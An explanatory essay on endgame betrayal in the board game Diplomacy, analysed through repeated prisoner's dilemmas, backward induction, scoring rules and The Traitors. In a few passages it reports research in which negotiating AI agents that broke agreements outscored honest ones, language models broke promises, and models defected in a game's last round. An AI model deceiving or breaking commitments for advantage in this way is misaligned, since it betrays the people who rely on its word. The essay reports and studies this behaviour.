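# Endgame betrayal in Diplomacy and the shadow of the future

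## How promises are made, broken and scored in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Players spend most of a game talking. They form alliances, plan joint attacks and promise to leave one another's borders alone. The rules don't enforce these promises and only one player can win outright, so each ally has to wonder when the other will break the alliance. Endgame betrayal means breaking an alliance near the end of the game, when the betrayed partner has little time to respond. Linguists, game theorists and builders of artificial agents have studied Diplomacy, partly because online games record what players promised and what they then did.

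### The board, the turns and the orders

Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The players assign the powers at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. The board has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, provinces that each support one army or fleet for their owner. Six powers begin with three centres and Russia begins with four, which leaves 12 unowned. Players usually take those 12 within the first two or three game years. After that, one player can gain a centre only if another loses it.

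A game starts in 1901, and every year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Before each turn the players talk, mostly in private and in pairs. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, sets 30 minutes of talk before the opening turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Online games run far more slowly. In the 249 that Niculae, Kumar and colleagues studied in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a season lasted nine days on average, and half the games contained more than 515 messages between players.

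After negotiating, each player secretly writes an order for every unit, and all the players reveal their orders together. There are no dice, so the orders alone determine the result. After the fall turn, a player gains every centre that one of their units occupies, and in winter each player adds or removes units to match their new number of centres. A unit that passes through a centre in spring and leaves before the end of fall does not capture it. The rules forbid talk during winter and retreats.

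Players in Diplomacy make promises during negotiation but commit to their actions only after it ends. Their partners learn of those actions too late to respond that turn.

### Why a player needs an ally

All units have the same strength, so one unit cannot push out another without help. That help is a support order, in which a unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's.

Niculae and colleagues give an example of how support decides an attack. England has an army in Belgium, Germany has one next door in Ruhr, and France has one in Burgundy, which borders both. If England orders its army into Ruhr and Germany's army holds, the strengths are equal at one each and nothing moves. If France also writes "A Bur S A Bel–Ruh", meaning that its army in Burgundy supports the move from Belgium to Ruhr, England attacks with a strength of two and takes the province, and the German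 army has to retreat or leave the board. If a second German army in Munich supported the first, the strengths would be equal again and the attack would fail.

To give this support, France has to keep its army in place for the season. England has to tell France where its own army is going, because a support order works only if it names the exact move being supported. France can use that knowledge against England. Suppose France also has an army in Picardy and uses it to support a move from Burgundy into Belgium. England's unsupported attack on Ruhr fails, the French army enters Belgium with a strength of two, and England's army must retreat. If this happens in the fall, Belgium becomes a French supply centre, so France can keep one more unit and England one fewer.

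Two units can dislodge a lone defender without another player's help, but powers start with three or four units and have neighbours on several sides, so moving two units against one neighbour leaves a border open to another. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an agent that Meta built to play the game, concludes that players often cannot make effective progress on their own. Brad Hardy, who uses the game in a course for U.S. Army strategists, writes in War Room, the Army War College's online publication, that no power can succeed with its own units alone.

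An alliance is a standing agreement between players to coordinate their orders against others and not to attack each other. The peace is often as useful as the coordination, because two allies who move their units off their shared border can use them on another front.

Under the official rules, players may say whatever they like, and no agreement between them is binding, even a signed one. The rules enforce only the orders, and a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake.

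The Key Lepanto shows the kind of bargain that is hard to make without a guarantee. Italy and Austria secretly agree to attack Turkey. Italy then marches into Austrian territory as though breaking the alliance, Austria pretends to be furious, and the two launch a joint attack on Turkey, which expected them to fight each other. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* reports that Austria very often refuses the plan because nothing would force the Italian armies to leave Austrian territory. In another game, the paper's author played England and swore an oath of alliance with a friend who was playing France. They made the oath inside a separate medieval role-playing game, whose law took land and titles from oath-breakers. France could then let England occupy Brest, a French home centre, to convince Germany that the two were at war. England won, but the author lost a friend over the oath and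 was accused of cheating. This is one anecdote, but with a guarantee France accepted much the same plan that Austria often refuses for lack of one.

### What counts as a stab

Players use the word "stab" for an attack on an ally who expects the alliance to hold, but strategy writers define it differently. Hazelton's *To Stab or Not To Stab?* describes a betrayal of trust, usually an attack on a player with good reason to believe that no attack would come. It includes small cases, such as Italy moving into Piedmont after agreeing with France to leave it empty. Beyerlein's *Stabbing Made Easy* counts only an attack on an ally so overwhelming that it wins the game or finishes the victim as a serious opponent. Beyerlein's definition suits advice to players, but it would mislead anyone trying to work out when betrayal is worthwhile, because it excludes failed and half-hearted attacks.

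In the wider sense, an attack is a stab when the victim expected not to be attacked. An open change of sides is different because the player announces that the alliance is over, or both partners know the terms on which it lapses, and the other side has a chance to bring units home. Hazelton lists a "legal" stab, in which two players sign an agreement that states when it may end and one of them attacks as soon as the condition is met. This is closer to an open change of sides, although it will still surprise a partner who skimmed the terms. Attackers also have a motive to disguise a stab. Birsan, in *Stabbing in the Spring or the Fall*, advises players to make it look like an ordinary attack or, better still, like a "reaction" to events. An attacker's explanation afterwards is therefore weak evidence of whether the attack was a stab, and messages sent beforehand are better evidence.

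Honest mistakes can be hard to tell from stabs. Hazelton gives the example of a player who promises to move a fleet from Kiel to the Helgoland Bight, abbreviated HEL, but writes "Hol", which sends it to Holland, a supply centre. A real slip and a feigned one look identical on paper, so the ally can only judge by what the fleet does next. Hazelton recommends the feigned slip as perfectly acceptable play.

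Players also tell many lies that break no agreement. In the Key Lepanto, Italy and Austria deceive Turkey, to whom neither has promised anything, and their own alliance survives. If Italy then decides to keep the Austrian provinces it has occupied, it stabs Austria. Renegade Game Studios gives a smaller example, in which Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany had ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin, and neither can move. Russia broke an agreement if Germany had offered something in return for Prussia, but only lied if it had volunteered the information. Neither would be a stab, because Russia attacked nobody.

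Broken promises include more than stabs. A player can also break a promise by withholding support, as when France says it will help in Ruhr but orders its army to hold. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of language models playing the game, counts a promise as broken if the model violates it directly, violates it indirectly or fails to act on it. Its rate of broken promises therefore includes missing support as well as invasion and should not be read as a rate of stabbing. Orders can also make allies look like enemies. Niculae and colleagues, who identify friends and enemies from the orders, disregard cases in which two players move into the same empty province, because allies sometimes arrange such a collision to keep the province vacant.

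### How a game ends

A solo is an outright win by one player who owns at least 18 of the 34 supply centres. In the scoring that Brown and colleagues describe, the soloist receives everything and the other six players receive nothing. Solos are uncommon.

A draw is a game that ends with no solo. The players can agree to one at any point, but under the official rules everyone who still owns a centre must consent, and they all share equally. A survivor with two centres therefore gets as much as one with 15, and can veto the draw.

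The game can also stop at an end date, a game year fixed in advance. The previous edition of the rules, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), mentions only the solo and the agreed draw. The 2023 edition adds a limit on turns or hours, after which the player with the most centres wins. Tournaments usually treat the position at the end date as a draw and convert it into points, and the formula affects what a late stab is worth. When Meta's researchers entered their agent in games against people, play stopped at the end of 1908, and each player's share of the points depended on the square of their centre count.

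In a game that stops after 1908, players know from the start that fall 1908 is the sixteenth and last turn for movement orders. Under the older rules, which set no end date, they cannot know in advance which turn will be the last.

### The shadow of the future

The shadow of the future is the influence that expected later dealings have on a player's choice now. A player who expects to need an ally next year, or to suffer that ally's revenge, has a reason to keep a promise today even though no rule requires it.

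*Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes the standard case. France and Germany have emptied their common border to fight England together, and England is resisting stubbornly. The French player notices that Berlin is open, and the German player sees a similar opening in France. If both keep the alliance, they will probably divide England between them. If France attacks alone, it quickly takes a lot of German land. If both attack, or both grow suspicious and pull units back to the border, neither gains anything there and the war against England stalls.

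If France attacks Germany, almost all of its losses come in later turns. Germany stops helping against England and turns its armies on France, and other players become warier of French promises. With ten turns left, these losses can easily exceed the value of a few German centres, but on the last turn they are zero. Game theorists express this comparison as an inequality in which the chance of another round is central.

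Experienced players reason similarly without the algebra. Hazelton's one golden rule is never to stab unless the victim cannot retaliate. Beyerlein approves of a stab that wins the game on the spot, since revenge then comes too late, and warns against a mid-game stab that gains only two or three centres and loses the ally's help. Beyerlein also approves of an opening stab if it cripples a neighbour at once, which suggests that betrayal doesn't belong only to the end of the game. Retaliation can become impossible because time has run out, because somebody has reached 18 centres, or because the victim has no units left, and this can happen as early as 1902. This advice rests on the judgement of seasoned players, not on data from many games.

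The same logic applies within a single year. Birsan points out that in a face-to-face game, a fall stab leads straight into the winter adjustments, when the victim cannot talk to anyone, while a spring stab leaves a round of negotiation and another set of orders before any centre changes owner. If the game has an end date, no spring follows a stab on the final fall turn.

Three features of Diplomacy keep the shadow of the future short. The game is finite, so some turn is the last one, whether or not the players can identify it beforehand. Only one player can win outright. Allies may settle for a shared result, but a solo win carries more prestige, as Niculae and colleagues note, and an alliance can break up when one member sees a chance of it. Finally, the rules carry nothing over between games, so a promise broken in one game has no formal consequence in another.

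Players do not always treat each game as separate. Hazelton and Beyerlein warn that a reputation for stabbing follows a player into later games. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes how its writer, stabbed by Turkey, deliberately handed the game to Turkey's rival Germany to deter regular opponents from stabbing in future games. A reader who had played a few dozen games at college objected in the comments that everyone in that circle thought it wrong to carry a grudge across games, and that a player who could gain a much better position by stabbing ought to do it.

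## Theory: what a promise is worth when the end is near

Game theorists study the choice between keeping and breaking a promise with a much simpler game than Diplomacy, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores 3 (R, the reward), and if both defect, each scores 1 (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector scores 5 (T, the temptation) and the other player scores 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

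A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who meet once and care only about their own scores will both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. France and Germany face much the same choice in any single season after they have emptied their common border to fight England.

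### The threat that sustains cooperation

Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after every round the same two players play another with probability w, the continuation probability. Suppose also that both follow what Rasmusen (2005) calls the Grim Strategy in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. Under this strategy, a player cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

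A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the same steps give

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The defector gains T − R, which is 2 points, once, and loses R − P, also 2 points, in each later round. When w is 0.5, the game lasts one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel. When w is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. When w is 0.2, cooperating is worth only 3.75 points and defecting 5.25.

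A milder punishment needs a longer expected future to deter defection. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent could exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make that unprofitable, w has to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two-thirds.

Even when w is high enough, cooperation is not certain. If both players always defect, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, however likely another round is. Rasmusen explains that when players are patient and the game is unlikely to end soon, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

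A threat also has to be worth carrying out. The Grim Strategy's threat is, because a player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too. Rasmusen points out that tit for tat usually fails this test if the players are perfectly patient, since a victim who retaliates starts an endless exchange of defections and would do better to overlook the first one. Similarly, a stabbed Diplomacy player may do worse by fighting the attacker to the end than by accepting the loss and making a new deal.

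### Working back from a known last round

The threshold applies only if another round is always possible. When all the players know which round is last, they can reason backward from it, a method called backward induction.

In the classic example, from Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter. If one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both firms. It seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

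In the twentieth town, however, there is no later competitor left to deter, so the chain will share the market, and the competitor, knowing this, will enter. The nineteenth competitor can work out that a price war in its town would not change what happens in the twentieth, and that the chain will therefore share there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

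Cooperation unravels in the same way in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the last round nobody can be punished later, so both players defect. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, defecting in round nine goes unpunished too, and so on back to round one. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Rasmusen shows that the result doesn't depend on ruling out empty threats, because in every equilibrium the players defect in every round.

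Selten did not think people would behave like this. He called the gap between the theory and plausible behaviour a paradox, and suggested that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality. Experimenters had already seen the gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where players commonly cooperate for at least part of a game whose length they know. Some language models do something similar. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found models that cooperated for much of a ten-round game and always defected in the tenth.

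Backward induction depends on demanding assumptions. Both players must know the number of rounds, each must know that the other knows it, and each must be sure that the other will reason the same way. Game theorists have found several ways cooperation can survive when one of these assumptions fails or the last round is not a plain prisoner's dilemma.

### Doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about the other player can be enough to sustain cooperation. In their model, two players, Row and Column, know how many rounds they will play. Column thinks that Row is probably an ordinary self-interested player, but allows a small probability, δ, that Row can only play tit for tat.

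An ordinary Row now has a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player. If Row defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect for the rest of the game. Row gains once but loses the benefit of cooperation in every remaining round. Column does well by cooperating with a Row who acts like a tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In a very long game, the players therefore cooperate in almost every round and defect only near the end.

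The limit can still be large. The proof guarantees that Row copies tit for tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain, where a is the temptation payoff and b is the sucker's payoff. These are measured on a scale where mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1, so the payoffs of 5 and 0 become 2 and −0.5. If δ is 10%, the guarantee holds only while more than 62 rounds remain. A Diplomacy game that stops after 1908 has 16 rounds, so the guarantee would cover the first round only if δ were above about 43%.

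Cooperation need not fail in short games, however. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose and give a case in which the formula allows ten rounds of defection although there should be only one. Andreoni and Miller test the model directly in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Cooperation can last even if Column has no real doubt that Row is an ordinary player. Suppose Column knows this, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still play tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will pretend to be deceived because Column does better that way than by exposing Row. Experienced allies in Diplomacy may be in this position, each knowing that the other would stab them but gaining from a show of trust.

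Kreps and colleagues also consider players who may suspect each other of simply enjoying mutual cooperation. The two can cooperate until the last few rounds if both have this suspicion, but not if only one does. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium. In Diplomacy, Germany and France would each have to suspect the other of valuing loyalty for its own sake.

### Something left to lose at the end

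In the prisoner's dilemma, the last round can end in only one way, so a player can't be rewarded or punished there. In many other games, it can end in more than one way. Benoit and Krishna (1985) prove in *Finitely Repeated Games* that under weak conditions a long enough game with a known end can support almost any average payoff that is feasible and gives each player at least what they could secure alone. The main condition is that each player has more than one possible equilibrium payoff in a single round.

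For example, the prisoner's dilemma above could have a third action, "settle". If both players settle, each scores 2. If only one settles, both score 0. Mutual settling and mutual defection are now both equilibria, worth 2 and 1 points a round to each player. The players can agree to cooperate until three rounds remain and then settle, but to defect for the rest of the game if either breaks the agreement. In the last round before the final three, keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 points and breaking it is worth 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so the players have a reason to cooperate even though they know exactly when the game will end.

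Benoît and Krishna later brought these results together in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1996). They treat any repeated game as ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", and ask whether the players can threaten each other severely enough in the end-game. In one of their end-games, each player names a way to divide a prize. If they name the same division, they receive those shares, and otherwise they get nothing. A large enough prize can support cooperation in all the earlier rounds, and if the players can respond to each other often enough, a prize of any size is enough.

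An agreed draw in Diplomacy works a little like this prize, because a betrayed ally who is still on the board can veto it. The threat of a veto is weaker than in the model, since a player who vetoes a draw also gives up their own share for the time being.

### An end that nobody can date

An uncertain end removes the round from which backward induction starts only if the game has no fixed limit. Rasmusen contrasts a game with a constant probability of ending after each round with one that will end at some unknown date before a fixed limit. In the first game the future looks the same after every round, but in the second the longest possible future gets shorter each round, and the game behaves like one with a known end. Friends who agree to stop "some time before midnight" therefore have a last turn to reason from, even if they often stop earlier.

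Benoît and Krishna show that cooperation can unravel even in a game with no limit on the number of rounds. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and the continuation probability starts high and falls towards one-half without ever reaching it. If the temptation payoff is 4, the threshold for cooperation is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The continuation probability always stays above this, so cooperation can last. If the temptation payoff is 5, the threshold is 0.6. The continuation probability eventually falls below this, making cooperation impossible from then on. Reasoning backwards from that point, the players defect from the first round.

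*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is also possible in a game with a fixed end if the game's length is not quite common knowledge. The result depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge, so an end date printed in the tournament rules, which everyone has read and knows that everyone else has read, is about as bad for cooperation as possible.

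Some theorists would go further and treat every repeated game as endless. Benoît and Krishna report that Ariel Rubinstein held this view in 1991 because he thought players perceive even short games with a known end as endless. Benoît and Krishna reject the view, partly because a model with no end gives little reason to expect the late collapse of cooperation that experimenters typically see. Their objection is especially strong for Diplomacy, where the late collapse is what needs explaining.

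### When punishment comes too late

None of these escapes helps if a defection ends the game. Vincent Knight, a mathematician, states this point exactly in *Vote-Left* (2026), a study of *The Traitors*, a television game in which a few secret Traitors play against a larger group called the Faithful. Every day the players vote to banish somebody, and every night the Traitors "murder" one of the Faithful. In the version Knight analyses, the Faithful win when no Traitors remain, and the Traitors win as soon as they make up half of the survivors.

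Knight proposes that each player vote for the next person in an agreed order, so that everybody receives one vote and chance decides who leaves. Anyone who votes differently is immediately visible, and the others vote that player out the next day. Knight observes that no threat of punishment can deter a "terminal" deviation, meaning one that decides the game before the next day's vote. In a separate lemma, Knight proves that the only terminal deviation in the main part of the game is a vote against the last remaining Traitor by one of the Faithful, who has to guess who the Traitor is.

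Near the end of the game, the Traitors are also safe from punishment. Suppose there are seven players, two of them Traitors, and the Traitors break the agreement and combine their votes against one of the Faithful. After the banishment and the night's murder, three Faithful and two Traitors remain, so the Faithful can vote out a Traitor in punishment. With six players, the same attack leaves two Faithful and two Traitors, and the Traitors win before the punishment vote can take place. In general, punishment comes too late once the number of players is at most two more than twice the number of Traitors.

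In Diplomacy, a stab that takes the attacker to 18 centres is terminal in this sense, and so is any stab on the final fall turn of a game with an end date. Allies can't deter either one by threatening to retaliate within the game. They can only make the stab harder to carry out, for instance by keeping units at home, or rely on something outside the game, such as punishment by strangers who hear about it.

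### The clock and the board

Rasmusen defines a repeated game as one in which the players face the same decision in the same environment every time, and only the history changes. Diplomacy doesn't fit this definition because units move, centres change hands, and a player who stabs an ally in one season faces a different opponent in the next. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built negotiating agents for the game and found that agents which broke agreements could beat those which kept them. They used a neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning from the current position. The value of keeping a promise changes with that position.

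The shadow of the future can therefore shrink because fewer turns remain in which anybody could retaliate, or because the victim loses the means to retaliate. In *The Traitors* these happen together, because two players leave in every full round. In Diplomacy they can happen years apart. A victim with one army in 1903 has plenty of time for revenge but is too weak to take it, whereas a victim with ten armies in fall 1908 has run out of time.

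The position on the board affects the threshold. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the continuation probability must be at least 0.5. If the victim is too weak to do much harm, the attacker's payoff after a defection, P, rises towards R. With P = 2 the threshold becomes 2/3, and with P = 2.9 it is about 0.95. If P reaches 3, the attacker loses nothing by having defected, and no continuation probability short of certainty is high enough. A larger temptation also raises the threshold. If an unguarded home centre raises T from 5 to 13, with P still at 1, the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.83.

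The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out how a successful stab changes later play. A defector meets the same opponent, with the same options, in the next round. In Diplomacy, a stab takes centres from the victim and so removes units the victim would have used to hit back. The attacker can therefore partly choose how severe the retaliation will be.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any record of play. France and Germany are allies in a game that stops after fall 1908. If France stabs Germany, its chance of winning rises at once by 0.15. Germany then fights back and reduces France's chance by 0.03 in each later season, counting only the spring and fall turns. If n seasons remain after the stab, France's net change is

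0.15 − 0.03n.

The stab pays when n is less than 0.15/0.03, which is 5.

| Turn of the stab | Seasons left for retaliation | Loss to retaliation | Net change for France |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spring 1905 | 7 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Spring 1906 | 5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fall 1906 | 4 | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| Fall 1907 | 2 | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| Fall 1908 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |

The stab first becomes profitable in fall 1906, but if France is sure that Germany will stay loyal and leave the border open, it should wait until the last turn and keep the whole 0.15.

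If the game has no end date but continues after each season with probability w, the expected number of later seasons is w/(1 − w). France gains by stabbing when that number is below 5, that is, when w is below 5/6 (about 0.83). The threshold formula gives the same answer. T − R is 0.15 and R − P is 0.03, so (T − R)/(T − P) is 0.15/0.18, or 5/6.

The position on the board also affects when a stab is worthwhile. If Germany loses so many units in the stab that its retaliation halves every season, France loses 0.03, then 0.015, then 0.0075 and so on. These losses total less than 0.06, so France keeps at least 0.09 of its initial gain of 0.15, whether it attacks in 1902 or in 1908. If Germany instead keeps one unit at home, and that unit reduces France's initial gain to 0.06, a stab is worthwhile only when fewer than two seasons remain after it, that is, in the two turns of 1908.

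The example simply adds up gains and losses, which is reasonable only over a few seasons, because France cannot lose more than its entire chance of winning. It also leaves out the other five players, who may profit from the war or join it.

### How far back the stab moves

Germany can make the same calculation. Suppose it has an equally good opportunity to attack France, and that each side loses 0.03 a season in a war between them, whoever starts it. If both attack in fall 1906, neither surprises the other, so neither gains ground. Each then loses 0.12 over the next four seasons.

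France would do better to attack in spring 1906. It would gain 0.15 from the surprise and lose 0.15 over five seasons of war, for a net change of 0 instead of −0.12. In the table above, a stab in spring 1906 was not worthwhile because the alternative was a lasting peace. Now the alternative is a war that will start one turn later anyway, so attacking early adds only one season of fighting. Germany can see this too and prefers to attack in fall 1905. Each step back loses 0.03 to an extra season of war and gains 0.15 from surprise, so the same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, back to the start of the alliance. This is backward induction again, with each player attacking early because they expect the other to.

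The argument requires France to be certain that Germany will attack, but in practice France can only guess. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal proposed that players in games where each can see all earlier moves should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backwards using those probabilities. Diplomacy players give their orders simultaneously, but the approach still applies.

With ten seasons left, stabbing now gives France a net change of 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. If France waits and Germany attacks next season, France faces nine seasons of war and loses 0.27. If Germany never attacks, France loses nothing. Attacking first is better only if France thinks the chance of a German attack next season is above 0.15/0.27, or about 56%. With eight seasons left the figure is 43%, and with six it is 20%. France would also lose some ground to a surprise attack, which lowers these percentages,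 while its own chance to stab later raises them. Either way, breaking an alliance early takes much stronger suspicion than breaking it late. A player who is fairly confident of an ally can reasonably keep the peace in 1903, but would need more confidence to do so in 1906.

How early allies stab also depends on what the last seasons are worth to players who no longer trust each other. In Knight's game, when five players remain and one is a Traitor, a Faithful player who expects the Faithful to lose the final phase for certain has a 1/5 chance of winning by keeping to the agreed vote. Breaking the agreement and guessing at the Traitor gives a 1/4 chance, so the player gambles early. Knight's remedy is for the Faithful to vote at random in the final phase, when punishment no longer works. This gives them some chance of surviving that phase and raises the chance of winning by keeping the agreement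 to 1/3, which is better than gambling early. For Diplomacy allies, the equivalent is a position that each can defend after the alliance has ended. If France knows that it could hold its own centres through 1908 without German goodwill, it has less to fear from waiting.

Finally, an ally who expects a stab can defend itself instead of stabbing first. Germany can move a unit back to the border, though this weakens its attack on England. If France sees the move as a precaution, the alliance can continue with both sides less tempted to stab. But if France takes it for the start of an attack, it may provoke the stab it was meant to prevent.

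## How a single winner and the scoring rule set the price of a stab

The 0.15 that France gained by stabbing Germany in the worked example was chosen for illustration. In a real game, the gain depends on how close France is to 18 centres, how many players are left, and what a player gets if nobody wins.

### Why two players have nothing to promise

Suppose France and Italy are the only players left. Every centre France gains is one that Italy loses, and if one wins, the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because gains and losses always cancel out. No agreement can leave both players better off, so neither has a reason to offer one or to believe the other's offer.

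Rosen gives an example from the opening in *Diplomacy and Game Theory*. France has moved its army from Marseilles to Spain, an unowned centre, and Italy has unexpectedly moved an army next to Marseilles. In the fall, France can send its army back or stay and capture Spain, while Italy can attack Marseilles or hold. If France goes back and Italy holds, France loses 2 points because it has given up Spain for nothing. If France stays and Italy attacks, France loses 5. In the other two cases, neither side gains. With these values, which Rosen chose roughly, France does best to go back with a probability of 5/7, which limits its average loss to 10/7 points whatever Italy does.

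Suppose Italy promises to hold. If France believed this, it would stay in Spain, and Italy could gain 5 points by attacking. Italy would make the same promise whether or not it planned to attack, so France should ignore it.

Two players can still agree to a draw. But if a solo is worth 1 point and a two-way draw gives each player half a point, the total is the same either way. They will both want the draw only if neither expects to gain by fighting on.

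### What a third player adds

With a third player on the board, two allies can both gain at that player's expense. Rosen models this with three players, A, B and C, in equal positions. Each can hold, attack both of the others, or attack one and support the other's attack on it. An attack takes 1 point from its target. Support from another player raises the loss by 2 points, and the target lowers it by 1 if it attacks back.

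If all three attack both rivals, everyone scores 0. If A and B support each other against C, they score 2 each and C loses 4. But if B accepts A's support and attacks A as well, B scores 3 and A loses 1. (Rosen prints 0 for A, but the scoring rule he gives makes it −1.)

A and B therefore face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Under the Grim Strategy, their alliance can last if the chance of another turn is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or one-third. If C disappears, A and B can only attack each other or hold. Attacking a player who holds gains 1 point, and every other combination leaves both on 0, so both holding earns them no more than both attacking. The threshold becomes (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, so peace cannot last unless another turn is certain.

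Real alliances move from the first situation towards the second, because less is left for A and B to take together as they conquer C. C can also try to break up the alliance. C stands to lose 4 points, so it would gladly support A against B on terms that are better for A, and A has to weigh that offer against its promise to B.

In the 1950s, Hausner, Nash and colleagues built *So Long Sucker*, a four-player parlour game, around this problem. Only the last survivor wins. Players need to make unenforceable deals, but these are usually not enough to win. The designers warn in their introduction, reprinted in Cabinet's *The Games Game Theorists Play*, that "at some point it may be to the advantage of a player to renege". Later writers often describe betrayal in the game as necessary. It is not quite necessary in Diplomacy, because allies can settle for a draw.

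### The leader's problem

Suppose France has 15 centres, Germany 10 and Turkey 9. France and Germany are allies, and three German centres are within France's reach. When France had nine centres, taking three more would have brought it to 12 and started a long war. Now taking those three would win France the game, so Germany could not retaliate.

Germany can make the same calculation. If a draw gives each survivor a third of the points, Germany could lose its whole third in one turn. France's success has made it a more dangerous ally, even if it still intends to stay loyal, so Germany has a reason to bring units home or attack France first. Turkey would also lose its third, so it has a reason to help.

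A leader with 18 centres wins only by still holding them at the end of fall, which gives the others some time to respond. The map also helps the defenders. James (2021), in *Winning Diplomacy*, describes a band of provinces without supply centres that runs across the board, with 17 centres on either side. To win, a player has to take a centre on the far side, and rivals can often form a line that no attack can break. James warns that rivals will probably form this line if a leader waits until 16 centres to cross, and advises crossing early, even if it requires some sacrifice. A player who follows this advice may therefore need to stab an ally game years before reaching 18.

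Calhamer expected players to react to a leader in this way. In *The Tactics of Diplomacy* (1965), which he wrote in 1961, he observed that players continually shift their weight against the strongest player, and he thought it unlikely that any game would continue until somebody won.

An alliance against a leader can hold even between players who don't trust each other. In his 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer describes a postal game in which three players had 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 6 was willing to settle for second place, but any attack on the player with 11 would have let the leader win at once. The two weaker players joined forces and eventually got a three-way draw. Neither could gain by stabbing the other while the leader was one centre from winning.

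These alliances still often fail. Calhamer writes that players almost always form them too late, because they are badly placed to work together after fighting each other, and that some keep taking small shots at their new allies. According to Fall of Eagles' *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* (1978), many players refuse to forgive earlier stabs and then lack cooperation when they need it. Rosen adds that the leader only has to coordinate its own units, while its opponents must also coordinate with each other. A leader that has quarrelled with everyone may still win if its opponents have quarrelled more.

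### What a draw is worth

Whether players unite against a leader also depends on what they would get for stopping the leader. David Hood, writing in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2019), considers scoring the hobby's longest-running debate. Under the simplest rule, solo-only scoring, a solo earns everything and every other result earns nothing. This makes winning the only goal, so a player who can no longer win has no reason to keep a promise, break one, or stop somebody else from winning. Hood adds that solo-only tournaments would be very hard to score and that their games would last many hours longer.

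Draw-size scoring gives all the points to a soloist and otherwise divides them equally among the players in the draw. Hood traces it to Calhamer, who suggested 1 point for a win, half a point each for a two-way draw, a third each for a three-way draw, and so on.

Calhamer defended equal shares in a draw partly because any survivor might still win if the game went on, unlike an eliminated player. A large power that objects to sharing equally with a tiny one can refuse the draw and try to eliminate it first. If it can't, the tiny power has earned its place, perhaps through a strong position or a friend's protection. Equal shares also give the smallest power a reason to keep fighting when its collapse might let the leader win.

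The usual objection is that equal shares take no account of strength. After playing tournament games without a time limit, Norman came to think that the word "equally" should not be in the rule (*Scoring Draws*). Another weakness, which Calhamer himself saw, is that three or four players might stop trying to win and eliminate the others, then probably draw because they had not tried to weaken one another.

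Draw-size scoring therefore rewards a stab that shrinks the draw. Eliminating one of four survivors raises the others' shares from 25% to 33.3%, but the attack may go wrong and let somebody win, leaving the attackers with nothing. If the attack succeeds with probability p, its expected share is p × 33.3%, which exceeds 25% only when p is above 75%. With five survivors, p must be above 80%. One player made the same point in *How often do games draw?*, a webDiplomacy forum discussion, arguing that most people don't realise they need odds of three or four to one.

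The weak player can also retaliate when the larger powers are about to eliminate it. It will score nothing whether they succeed or another player wins, so it loses nothing by helping the leader reach 18 centres, which would leave the allies who turned on it with nothing as well. The same forum player considered this a rational response. A small power is therefore safest while a leader is close to winning, both because its allies need its units and because it could hand the leader the game.

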